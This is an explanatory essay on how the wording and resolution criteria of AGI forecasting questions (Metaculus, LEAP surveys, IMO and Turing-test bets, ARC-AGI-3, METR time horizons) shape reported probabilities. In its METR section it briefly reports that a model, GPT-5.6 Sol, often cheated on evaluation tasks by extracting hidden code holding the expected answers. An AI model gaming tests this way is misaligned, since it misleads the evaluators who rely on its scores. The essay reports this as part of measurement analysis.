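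Some people would rather look for evidence that an executive can't produce by making an announcement. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that AGI should show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected economic growth adds about one point to these rates. But real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes only part of the rise to spending on AI infrastructure. An adjudicator would still have to decide how much of any increase was due to AI, so interest rates work better as evidence about AGI than as a criterion for resolving a question.

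A panel can weigh this sort of evidence, and its fairness depends largely on who appoints it. Marcus and Miles Brundage have to agree on the judges for their bet, so either man can reject a candidate he thinks is biased. The weak-AGI question lets its author appoint two experts without anyone else's consent. Mutual agreement is the better arrangement when money is at stake, but a bettor who expects to lose could refuse every candidate, and the published terms don't specify who would then choose the judges.

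## How wording changes the probabilities forecasters give

Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date might reasonably give 55% to a question that resolves on a company's announcement and 35% to one that resolves on a list of tests. Readers who treat both answers as the person's probability for AGI can mistake a difference in criteria for a disagreement between forecasters or a change of mind.

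### From the milestone to the question

The calculation for company announcements works for any question. With $M$ for the milestone people care about, it is

$$P(\text{Yes}) = P(M)\,P(\text{Yes}\mid M) + P(\text{not }M)\,P(\text{Yes}\mid \text{not }M)$$

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by the deadline. If it arrives, there is a 60% chance that somebody will demonstrate it in the way the criteria require. If it doesn't, there is still a 10% chance that a lesser system will pass the tests. The forecaster should then answer

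$$0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.1=0.35$$

A reader who takes the 35% as the chance of AGI is 15 points too low. If the forecaster then learns that nobody plans to run one of the tests, the 60% might drop to 30% and the forecast to 20%. The reader could conclude that AGI had become much less likely, even though the forecaster's view of AI had not changed.

Rearranging the formula gives the chance of the milestone itself:

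$$P(M)=\frac{P(\text{Yes})-P(\text{Yes}\mid \text{not }M)}{P(\text{Yes}\mid M)-P(\text{Yes}\mid \text{not }M)}$$

Forecasters rarely publish the two conditional probabilities, and a great deal depends on them. Here is what a forecast of 35% implies under four sets of assumptions:

| Chance of Yes if AGI arrives | Chance of Yes if it doesn't | Implied chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 50% |
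| 90% | 10% | 31% |
| 40% | 5% | 86% |
| 60% | 30% | 17% |

The Brier score has the same problem, because it compares a forecast with the official resolution. Suppose AGI arrives but the question resolves No because nobody organised the required Turing test. Three forecasters had answered the question, and all of them would have accepted the 60% and 10% above if they had thought about those figures.

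| Forecaster | Belief that AGI would arrive | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist who read only the title | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |
| Optimist who read the criteria | 90% | 55% | 0.30 |
| Sceptic who read the criteria | 10% | 15% | 0.02 |

The sceptic was wrong about the technology but has by far the best score. The careful optimist was mostly unlucky. If the optimists' beliefs are accurate, such questions resolve Yes 55% of the time, and the careful optimist can expect an average score of about 0.25. The optimist who reads only titles can expect 0.37, which is worse than the score from answering 50% to everything. But the first AGI arrives only once, so luck cannot even out, and people comparing the scores afterwards might conclude that the sceptic understood AI best.

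### Tasks, occupations and a gap of decades

The best-known wording effect in AI forecasting comes from surveys that Katja Grace and colleagues ran for the research group AI Impacts. In 2016 they asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would outperform people, and randomly gave each researcher one of two definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" meant that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concerned feasibility, whether or not anyone adopted the machines.

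| Survey | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Researchers asked about occupations gave later dates for full automation than those asked about tasks. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the dates for occupations should be no later, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. None of the researchers had to contradict themselves, because different people answered the two versions. The wording changed the forecasts by at least 69 years, far more than they moved over seven years of AI development. Between 2016 and 2023, they moved 14 years earlier for tasks and 22 years earlier for occupations.

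The definitions may not explain the whole difference between the two groups' forecasts. The researchers who answered about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the other group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people also dispute that an occupation is just a set of tasks. The surveys therefore show that the wording as a whole affects forecasts, but not how much each part of it contributes.

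Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Researchers who named the year when the chance would reach 50% tended to give earlier dates than those who gave the chance for a fixed year. A 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect for a very unlikely event, human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike.

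### A share of votes reported as a probability

The same institute later had trouble with the wording of one of its own questions. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) holds monthly surveys of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three surveys, which included 339 experts.

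One question described three scenarios for AI's abilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take a person up to five days. In the rapid one, no freelance programmer can outperform it, and it can write a Pulitzer-calibre novel. According to the report, the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%.

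But the survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030. A footnote to the report described the question in yet another way, so 23% had three possible meanings:

| Version | Meaning of 23% |
|---|---|
| Main text of the report | A 23% chance that the rapid scenario best matches the world |
| Footnote | A 23% chance that the panel chooses the rapid scenario |
| The survey itself | 23% of the panelists choose the rapid scenario |

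A critic raised two objections in the discussion of the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The first was that some of the reported results left out the words "best matching". If AI made no progress by 2030, the slow scenario would still be the best match, although much of it would be false. The second was that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that expectation. Similarly, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might put the chance of winning at 90%.

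The formula for $P(\text{Yes})$ shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Let $r$ be the chance of rapid progress, $s_1$ the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and $s_0$ the share that would choose it anyway. The expected share is

$$r\,s_1+(1-r)\,s_0$$

An expert who gives rapid AI progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of LEAP's panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should predict that 36% of the panel will choose it. A prediction of 23% implies a 4% chance of rapid progress with those shares, 16% if the shares are 90% and 10%, and 33% if they are 60% and 5%. LEAP's experts didn't supply the shares, so nobody can recover their probabilities of rapid progress from the survey.

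The best answer depends on the scoring rule. The institute uses squared error, so the best answer in this example is the average of the possible shares, 36%. Under absolute error, it would be the median, 20%. Few people would work this out during a long survey.

The institute accepted both objections to its reporting. By early December 2025 it had changed the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted the corrected wording that month.

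The correction didn't settle whether the respondents had understood the question. At least one superforecaster said he had answered with his own probability. The critics wanted the institute to ask respondents directly for their own probabilities. The institute's researchers replied that nobody could score those answers if people still disagreed in 2030 about which scenario had come true, whereas a panel's votes can be counted. Both sides have a point, and the obvious solution is to ask both questions, though this would make the survey longer.

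The slow scenario also remained in dispute. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, which the critic thought was far too much progress for the lowest option. One of the report's authors answered that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. He and his colleagues also maintained that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. This seems fair for the report as a whole, since most of its questions were about measurable things such as electricity use, but journalists were most likely to quote the scenario question.

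Members of the public expected less AI progress than experts in 71% of the report's comparisons, yet they gave the rapid scenario a higher probability (26%) than the experts did. They may have thought rapid progress was more likely. Alternatively, people with no firm idea of how the panel would vote may have split their probability roughly equally among the three options, which pulls the average towards 33%.

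Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used clearer wording in a later survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice, and told respondents to consider both how AI might develop and how much the experts might disagree about it. The median expert gave rapid progress 10%, while LEAP's median expert gave it 20% in 2025.

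The new wording may not explain the difference between the two surveys' results. LEAP's experts answered a shortened version of the new survey in February 2026, and their median was again 20%. If that version kept the new wording, the change made little difference to them, perhaps because many had already treated the original as a probability question. The surveys also had different mixes of experts, with economists making up 57% in one and 23% in the other. This can't fully explain the difference, because LEAP's economists also gave 20%, twice as much as the economists in the other survey. Karger and colleagues suggest that timing may have contributed, since their survey began four months before the LEAP wave.

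### Two Metaculus questions over eighteen months

The two AGI questions on Metaculus show how different criteria affect forecasts. In January 2025 the median for Anthony's question about weakly general AI was 11 December 2026, and in February the median for the stricter question was 4 April 2030. The table adds later forecasts, including one for the stricter question from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

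| Date of reading | Median, weak question | Median, stricter question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 3 years 4 months |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | – |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 | 4 years 5 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

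The probability forecasters give for AGI depends heavily on the criteria used to define it. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave weakly general AI more than a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. They gave the stricter version less than a 25% chance over the same period, and its lower-quartile arrival date was 26 March 2028. A newspaper could have reported either figure as the site's forecast for AGI.

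Between January 2025 and June 2026, a period of just under 17 months, the median date for the weak question moved 18 months later, so the forecast for weakly general AI stayed about two years away. The median date for the stricter question moved 34 months later. Then, within about five weeks, the weak question's date moved more than 9 months earlier and the stricter question's date moved about 27 months earlier.

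### Why the medians moved

The median of an open question tends to move later even if nobody changes their mind about AI, because each day without a resolution rules out another possible date. A later median therefore doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters expected slower progress.

In January 2025 the community gave the weak question a 25% chance of resolving by 10 September 2025, 50% by 11 December 2026 and 75% by 5 October 2029. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, about 40% of it lay before 20 June 2026. Forecasters who reached that day without a resolution, and who had learned nothing else, should have removed that 40% and scaled up the rest. Their new median would be the date at which the original cumulative probability reached

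$$0.40+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.40)=0.70$$

That is about March 2029. The same calculation for the stricter question gives mid-2033. The medians Metaculus showed on 20 June 2026 were June 2028 and February 2033, both earlier than these estimates. The passage of time can therefore account for all of the delay, and forecasters may even have become slightly more optimistic. (This is rough. The real probabilities weren't spread evenly, and adjudicators can backdate a resolution, so forecasters could sensibly have kept some of the 40%.)

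Other evidence also makes slower expected progress an unlikely cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. On a scale up to 10, where a technology like electricity rates 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These were not the Metaculus forecasters, and they rated impact by 2040 rather than predicting an arrival date, but their ratings would have fallen if they had come to expect slower progress.

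AI progress did not slow down either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. In the spring 2026 survey, for example, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

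A second possible cause is the weak question's test on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which no general-purpose system had publicly attempted in full. Such a test lowers $P(\text{Yes}\mid M)$ and can keep the median later than the abilities alone would justify. But it can't explain why the two medians moved together, because the stricter question has no Atari game. The stricter question has its own awkward test, the model car, but neither test changed while the dates were moving. GPT-6 Astra attempted the game in September, too late to explain the drop in July.

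The third possibility is that different people were forecasting. The weak question had 1,554 forecasters in January 2025, 1,663 in July 2025, when Anthony's median was May 2027, and about 1,800 a year later. Newcomers were a small minority, but Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so a few hundred active people can move a median, and forecasts from people who have stopped updating count for little.

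The published medians can show that the test found only in the weak question didn't drive the joint movement, and that the delay up to June 2026 doesn't require any loss of confidence in AI. But somebody would need to follow the same forecasters over time, as the institute did with its 264 forecasters, to tell whether the sudden shift in July came from people changing their minds or from a change in who was active.

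### Whether forecasters read the fine print

Metaculus forecasters consistently predict a later date for the stricter question. They may have read the criteria, but they could also have reached this order from the titles alone, because only the less strict question has "weakly" in its title.

LEAP gives more direct evidence that careful people misread questions. Its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, yet Murphy and colleagues excluded the answers to one question from their analysis "due to substantial misinterpretation". That question asked what percentage of weekly teaching time American schoolchildren would spend using AI tools.

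Sometimes a question's title and its details disagree, so even a careful reader can't be sure what to forecast. Karger and colleagues asked what fraction of national wealth the richest 10% of *individuals* in the United States would own, but the details below the question described the richest 10% of *households*. They later noted that the question should have said households. Two economists with identical expectations could have given different answers, depending on which wording they relied on.

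Background information can also influence a forecast. LEAP told its panel that generative AI assisted 2% of American working hours, and the median expert forecast 18% by 2030. By the time the report came out, a newer version of the source implied a figure of about 4.1%. The report could therefore describe 18% as roughly four times the current level, although it was nine times the figure the experts were given. An expert who had reached 18% by multiplying the baseline by nine would have answered about 37% if shown the newer figure.

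### How a forecast loses its conditions

Journalists and bloggers then shorten the forecasts, usually dropping the qualifications first. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* was about the weak question, whose median was then January 2026. The article mentions "weak human-like AI", but the headline omits "weak". The headline also presents the median, the date by which forecasters saw a 50% chance of resolution, as a plain prediction. January 2026 passed without a resolution. Somebody who saw only the headline would count that as a failure, but a forecaster who gives a 50% chance should expect that outcome half the time.

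At least two articles reported LEAP's 23% in its uncorrected form. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented it as the odds experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline, although the report had claimed only that the rapid scenario matched some of the leaders' statements. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* referred to "23% odds on rapid AI progress". Both articles treated a forecast of how a panel would vote on the best of three descriptions as a forecast about AI, and the institute's correction could not reach everyone who had read them.

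Morningstar may have made the opposite mistake with the survey of economists. Its article *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that 61% of economists expect moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Karger and colleagues had asked each economist for probabilities, and the median economist gave slow progress 39.9%, which leaves about 60% for the other two scenarios. Morningstar probably turned this kind of probability into a share of economists, but 61% could also be the share who thought slow progress less likely than not. These are different claims, because if every economist gave faster progress a 61% chance, all of them would expect it.

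Forecasters can drop conditions from their own results too. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen if it happened at all, and the median answer was 2050. The heading above these results in the institute's post mentions a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", without the condition.

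Putting the condition back changes the date. An 80% chance that it happens at all, and a 50% chance of 2050 or earlier if it does, give

$$0.8\times0.5=0.40$$

so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability has to be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the overall median falls in about 2057. (Combining medians like this is only approximate.) The post also describes AGI in two ways. The main text requires a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote refers instead to beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which sounds considerably harder.

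Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compared the 2050 date with two others. One was the "AGI 2027" prediction in that year's State of AI Report, which Lee criticised for having no definition to score it against. The other was the AI Futures Project's forecast of when AI will be able to take over a laboratory's coding. Lee gave the institute's definition of AGI almost in full, but left out the condition attached to its date. The comparison therefore puts an undefined event, a narrower milestone and a conditional forecast of a panel's opinion in one table, which makes the years look like forecasts of the same event.

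## When new criteria are justified, and how to write AI milestones that last

Conditions usually drop out of a forecast through carelessness, but people also change them deliberately after seeing a result, and others then accuse them of moving the goalposts. That accusation can refer to changing the rules of a question people have already forecast, adopting a better test for later questions, or answering a different question altogether. Each of these can be fair, but in different circumstances.

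### When a change is fair

Changing the rule of an open or settled question is nearly always unfair, because forecasters chose their probabilities based on the old rule. It is acceptable if everyone affected agrees, or if the change can't affect the result. For example, on 25 July 2024, the end of the title of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". The description already included the 2025 contest, so the change didn't hurt anyone who had read it, though the timing could have looked suspicious because Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal score the same day.

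Loosening a rule does as much damage as tightening it. Some people want Anthony's question about weakly general AI to resolve Yes because they think models have met it in spirit. That would penalise the forecasters who gave a later date because the criteria include an Atari game.

It is fair to use a harder test for later questions if the old result stands. A useful check is whether a sceptic can say before the next result what would satisfy them, rather than naming a new test only after a machine passes the old one. Marcus passes this check because he and Brundage published their ten tasks in December 2024 and agreed how many passes would be strong evidence.

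It is fair to judge a system by a new criterion if the person admits to doing so. Someone can honestly say, "It passed the five-minute test, but it can't remember last week." It would not be honest to say that the system "didn't really pass" for that reason, because the test didn't require it to remember last week.

Vague forecasts invite these disputes. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* graded this "False in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure. Taylor did not change the criterion, since Amodei had not chosen one. But a grader who picks the measure after the deadline can't expect the other side to accept the grade.

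### The AI effect and the Turing test

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the standard example. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess.

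People who then dropped chess as a test were right to do so, because Deep Blue had shown that a machine could win by searching about 200 million positions a second. The same behaviour is unreasonable if the only thing a person learned is that the machine passed. Let $G$ mean that a system is generally intelligent and $T$ that it passes a test. Then

$$\frac{P(G\mid T)}{P(\text{not }G\mid T)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(T\mid G)}{P(T\mid \text{not }G)}$$

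Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is generally intelligent. The sceptic also thinks a generally intelligent system would pass a given test with 90% probability, and any other system with 5%. A pass should raise the sceptic's estimate from 20% to 82%. If the sceptic now decides that a system without general intelligence had a 60% chance of passing, the estimate rises only to 27%. The argument is therefore almost entirely about how likely such a system was to pass. Raising that probability after the result is legitimate if the sceptic has found out how a system can pass without general intelligence.

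In 1950 Alan Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average judge in his test would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. To meet that standard, a machine must fool the judge at least 30% of the time. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 study, GPT-4.5 fooled judges 73% of the time with a persona and 36% without one. It passed 25 years later than Turing forecast, and a sceptic who had accepted his wording can't now demand a longer conversation.

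But the same study also gives good reason to use a harder test next time. It included ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's sentences back into questions. Judges took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time, which put a program with no understanding within seven points of Turing's threshold. The two-hour adversarial test in the stricter Metaculus question is a sensible replacement, and because that question predates the study by years, it could not have been a reaction to GPT-4.5.

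### Two claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued that language models already have general intelligence. Their best argument is that we should judge machines as we judge people. Nobody is good at everything or free of mistakes, and we don't inspect a person's brain before calling them intelligent. We would not hesitate to call a person intelligent if they could talk about almost any subject, solve Olympiad problems and help with research in many fields. On this view, critics keep adding requirements that no human meets.

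That is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection. It works less well against somebody who asks for an ordinary ability that models lack, such as storing new long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero in the Hendrycks assessment. (Even this isn't decisive, because people with severe amnesia can still be intelligent.)

Passing many different tests also makes it harder to dismiss each one as a weak proxy, unless the tests share a weakness. They may share one, because a computer can check the answers to most of them, and developers can train models heavily on tasks like that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried models on work that a computer can't check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people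 at scoring philosophical arguments.

Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, has a different claim to fairness because it published its criteria in August 2025, 13 months before it announced that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. It had defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It had also forecast that a first stage, "competent" AGI, would arrive between 2026 and 2030. While playing unfamiliar games, Astra wrote its own software tools and improved its notes. Forrester thinks that critics who deny that Astra is AGI are moving the definition towards superintelligence.

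Forrester kept its criteria fixed, but they are inconsistent. Its general definition of AGI requires autonomous action across domains, while its first stage, "competent AGI", requires only effective work in one domain under close supervision. A system can therefore reach the first stage without meeting the general definition. Forrester also judges that Astra barely passes the threshold on two of the three abilities, and calls collaboration "the thin leg". Fixing criteria in advance stops people from changing the standard, but a pass can still show that the standard was weak.

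Forrester gets the dates wrong in its complaint about Marcus. It objects that he helped develop one definition of AGI and then "shifted the debate" to the ten tasks, but the tasks came ten months before the definition. Marcus did switch from one of his published standards to another, which answers a different question, and it would be fair to ask him how Astra does on the definition he left out.

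### Olympiad gold with no points to spare

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In February 2022, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at below 8% and above 16%, respectively. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems perfectly, scoring 35 points out of 42, according to a Google DeepMind statement quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The cut-off for gold was also 35.

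It mattered who graded the proofs, because the score was exactly the gold cut-off and one lost point on any of the five would have turned gold into silver. The contest's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier, but it had recruited three former medallists to grade its answers. A question could therefore reasonably have required official grading, and it would then have resolved Yes only on Google DeepMind's result. The cut-off also changes every year with the contestants' scores. In 2024 it was 29, and Google DeepMind's systems scored 28.

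The form of the proofs was also open to dispute. The Manifold market's terms included "time controls etc." from the IMO Grand Challenge. That proposed competition required computer-checkable proofs from an open-source system released before the contest. Gemini wrote its proofs in ordinary English and was not open source. Yudkowsky had already called the open-source rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and forecast only that the technical capability would exist. But the exchange quoted in the market doesn't mention formal proofs, so "etc." may or may not include them. The better reading seems to be that formal proofs weren't required, because human contestants also write in ordinary language, but a trader who had looked up the Grand Challenge could reasonably have expected that they were.

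Traders argued longest about which contests counted. Months before the 2025 contest, one proposed counting a gold score by a new OpenAI model on the 2024 problems, if OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen them. Another replied that the AI had to exist before the contest it entered. Christiano then wrote that he would judge only on the 2025 contest, because his criterion had been an AI "built before the IMO". This was a good way to clarify an open question, because he was one of the two people whose acknowledgement could settle the market, he relied on the original wording, and he answered before anybody knew the result.

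Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally number six, at any of the contests up to 2025. AI met the gold milestone that year but missed the harder one, because every model failed problem six, as Planned Obsolescence notes. At the 2026 contest, several AI systems scored a perfect 42.

AI Forecast Ledger marks the gold medal as a "hit" for Yudkowsky. His forecast was better than Christiano's, but at a little over 16% he still thought the event was unlikely. Taking Christiano's forecast as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, their Brier scores are about 0.85 and 0.71 (lower is better), and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

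### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 had far more detailed rules than the Olympiad bet. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games on a coloured grid, in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many moves the AI needs. If $h$ is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who finished the level, and $a$ is the AI's count, the score for a level is

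$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that never finishes gets 0%. Official scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

The foundation had good reason to exclude harnesses from official scores in its original rules. It had hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one of the other public games but stayed at 0% on another. A score achieved with a harness like that depends heavily on whether the human designers' strategies suit the game.

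The official set-up also affected scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that this set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%, but the two scores came from different games. Sol's official score was 7.8%.

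François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that general settings available to every customer were acceptable, but anything custom-made for ARC-AGI-3 was not. When Astra arrived in September, ARC Prize therefore tested it with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which adds the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long records. Memory made much more difference than reasoning effort. Across six effort levels, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

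Under its current testing policy, ARC Prize recognises both harnesses, labels them separately, and caps each official run at $10,000. ARC Prize says its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems below that cost. Every Astra run that ARC Prize reported cost more, from about $17,000 to almost $50,000. Somebody could have asked in May 2026 whether a model would officially score at least 90% by the end of the year.

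| Rules the adjudicator applies | Astra's best recognised score | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules, without a harness | 62.7% at most | No |
| Current rules, with either harness | 99.9% | Yes |
| Current rules, with the $10,000 cap taken literally | None | No |

ARC Prize's change seems justified. It objected to harnesses because they bring in human knowledge of the games, and general memory features don't do that. It also kept publishing the 62.7% figure, so the old measure is still available. But a forecaster in May could only have read the original rules, and an adjudicator should apply those unless the question said that later versions would count.

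Astra also couldn't have won the foundation's $700,000 grand prize, which, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, goes to the first eligible agent to score 100%. Its score was a tenth of a point too low, and ARC Prize's general rules require open-source entries and exclude models that run over the internet. Although ARC Prize accepts that Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, it does not call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize now wants to test open-ended innovation. Adopting a better test this way is fair because Astra keeps its score on the current one.

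### A measure without a finish line

A milestone can also be a point on a continuous scale. The best-known scale for AI is METR's *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long tasks take a human expert. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts it will succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, and models are usually several times faster than experts.

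METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Forecasters can predict $h$ itself, so they don't have to agree on the point at which a model becomes impressive.

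The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is possible for the longest tasks, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

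Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon measured on one type of work also does not carry over to others. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen.

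GPT-5.6 Sol posed the worst problem for a forecasting question. It often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gave three estimates and considered none of them robust.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
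| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon by the end of the year. By early March she thought this was too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A Yes-or-No question with a threshold of 24 hours would resolve No on Sol's standard estimate and Yes on the other two.

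A continuous measure avoids disputes about where to set the threshold, but not about how to do the measuring. METR warns that its task set can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It also revises its methods, and METR (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. This was overdue, but a question that names only "METR's time horizon" now has several possible answers.

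### Seven rules and what they cost

Each of these disputes suggests something the question's author could have written down beforehand. None of the remedies is free.

| Rule | Dispute it would prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name a frozen version of the test, including the scoring code | Whether a horizon from before or after METR's correction counts | Mistakes stay in the test, and models may outgrow it |
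| State the harness and the budget | Whether Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% | A sensible limit today may exclude the normal method in three years |
| Control the training data | Whether a model solved the Olympiad problems or had seen them | New or secret tests are expensive, and outsiders have to trust whoever keeps them |
| Name an adjudicator and a successor | Which Olympiads count | The result depends on a few people's judgment and attention |
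| Find someone who commits to running the test | Whether Astra could pass a Turing test that nobody has given it | Somebody has to pay, possibly for years |
| Publish a strict and a loose version | Whether gold is enough without problem six | Fewer people forecast each one |
| Provide for unforeseen cases | Whether cheating counts as success | Discretion makes rulings harder to predict |

Ren and Khoja (2025) already do several of these things in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*. They ask whether AI will write a number theory paper good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by the end of 2029. They name the mathematician Daniel Litt as judge, limit computing to $100,000 per paper and require quality at the level of 2025, so a later rise in the journal's standards can't change the answer. They don't say who would judge if Litt were unavailable. In another question, about whether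 AI has stopped inventing facts, they exclude cases where a model cites a respected newspaper that later retracts its story.

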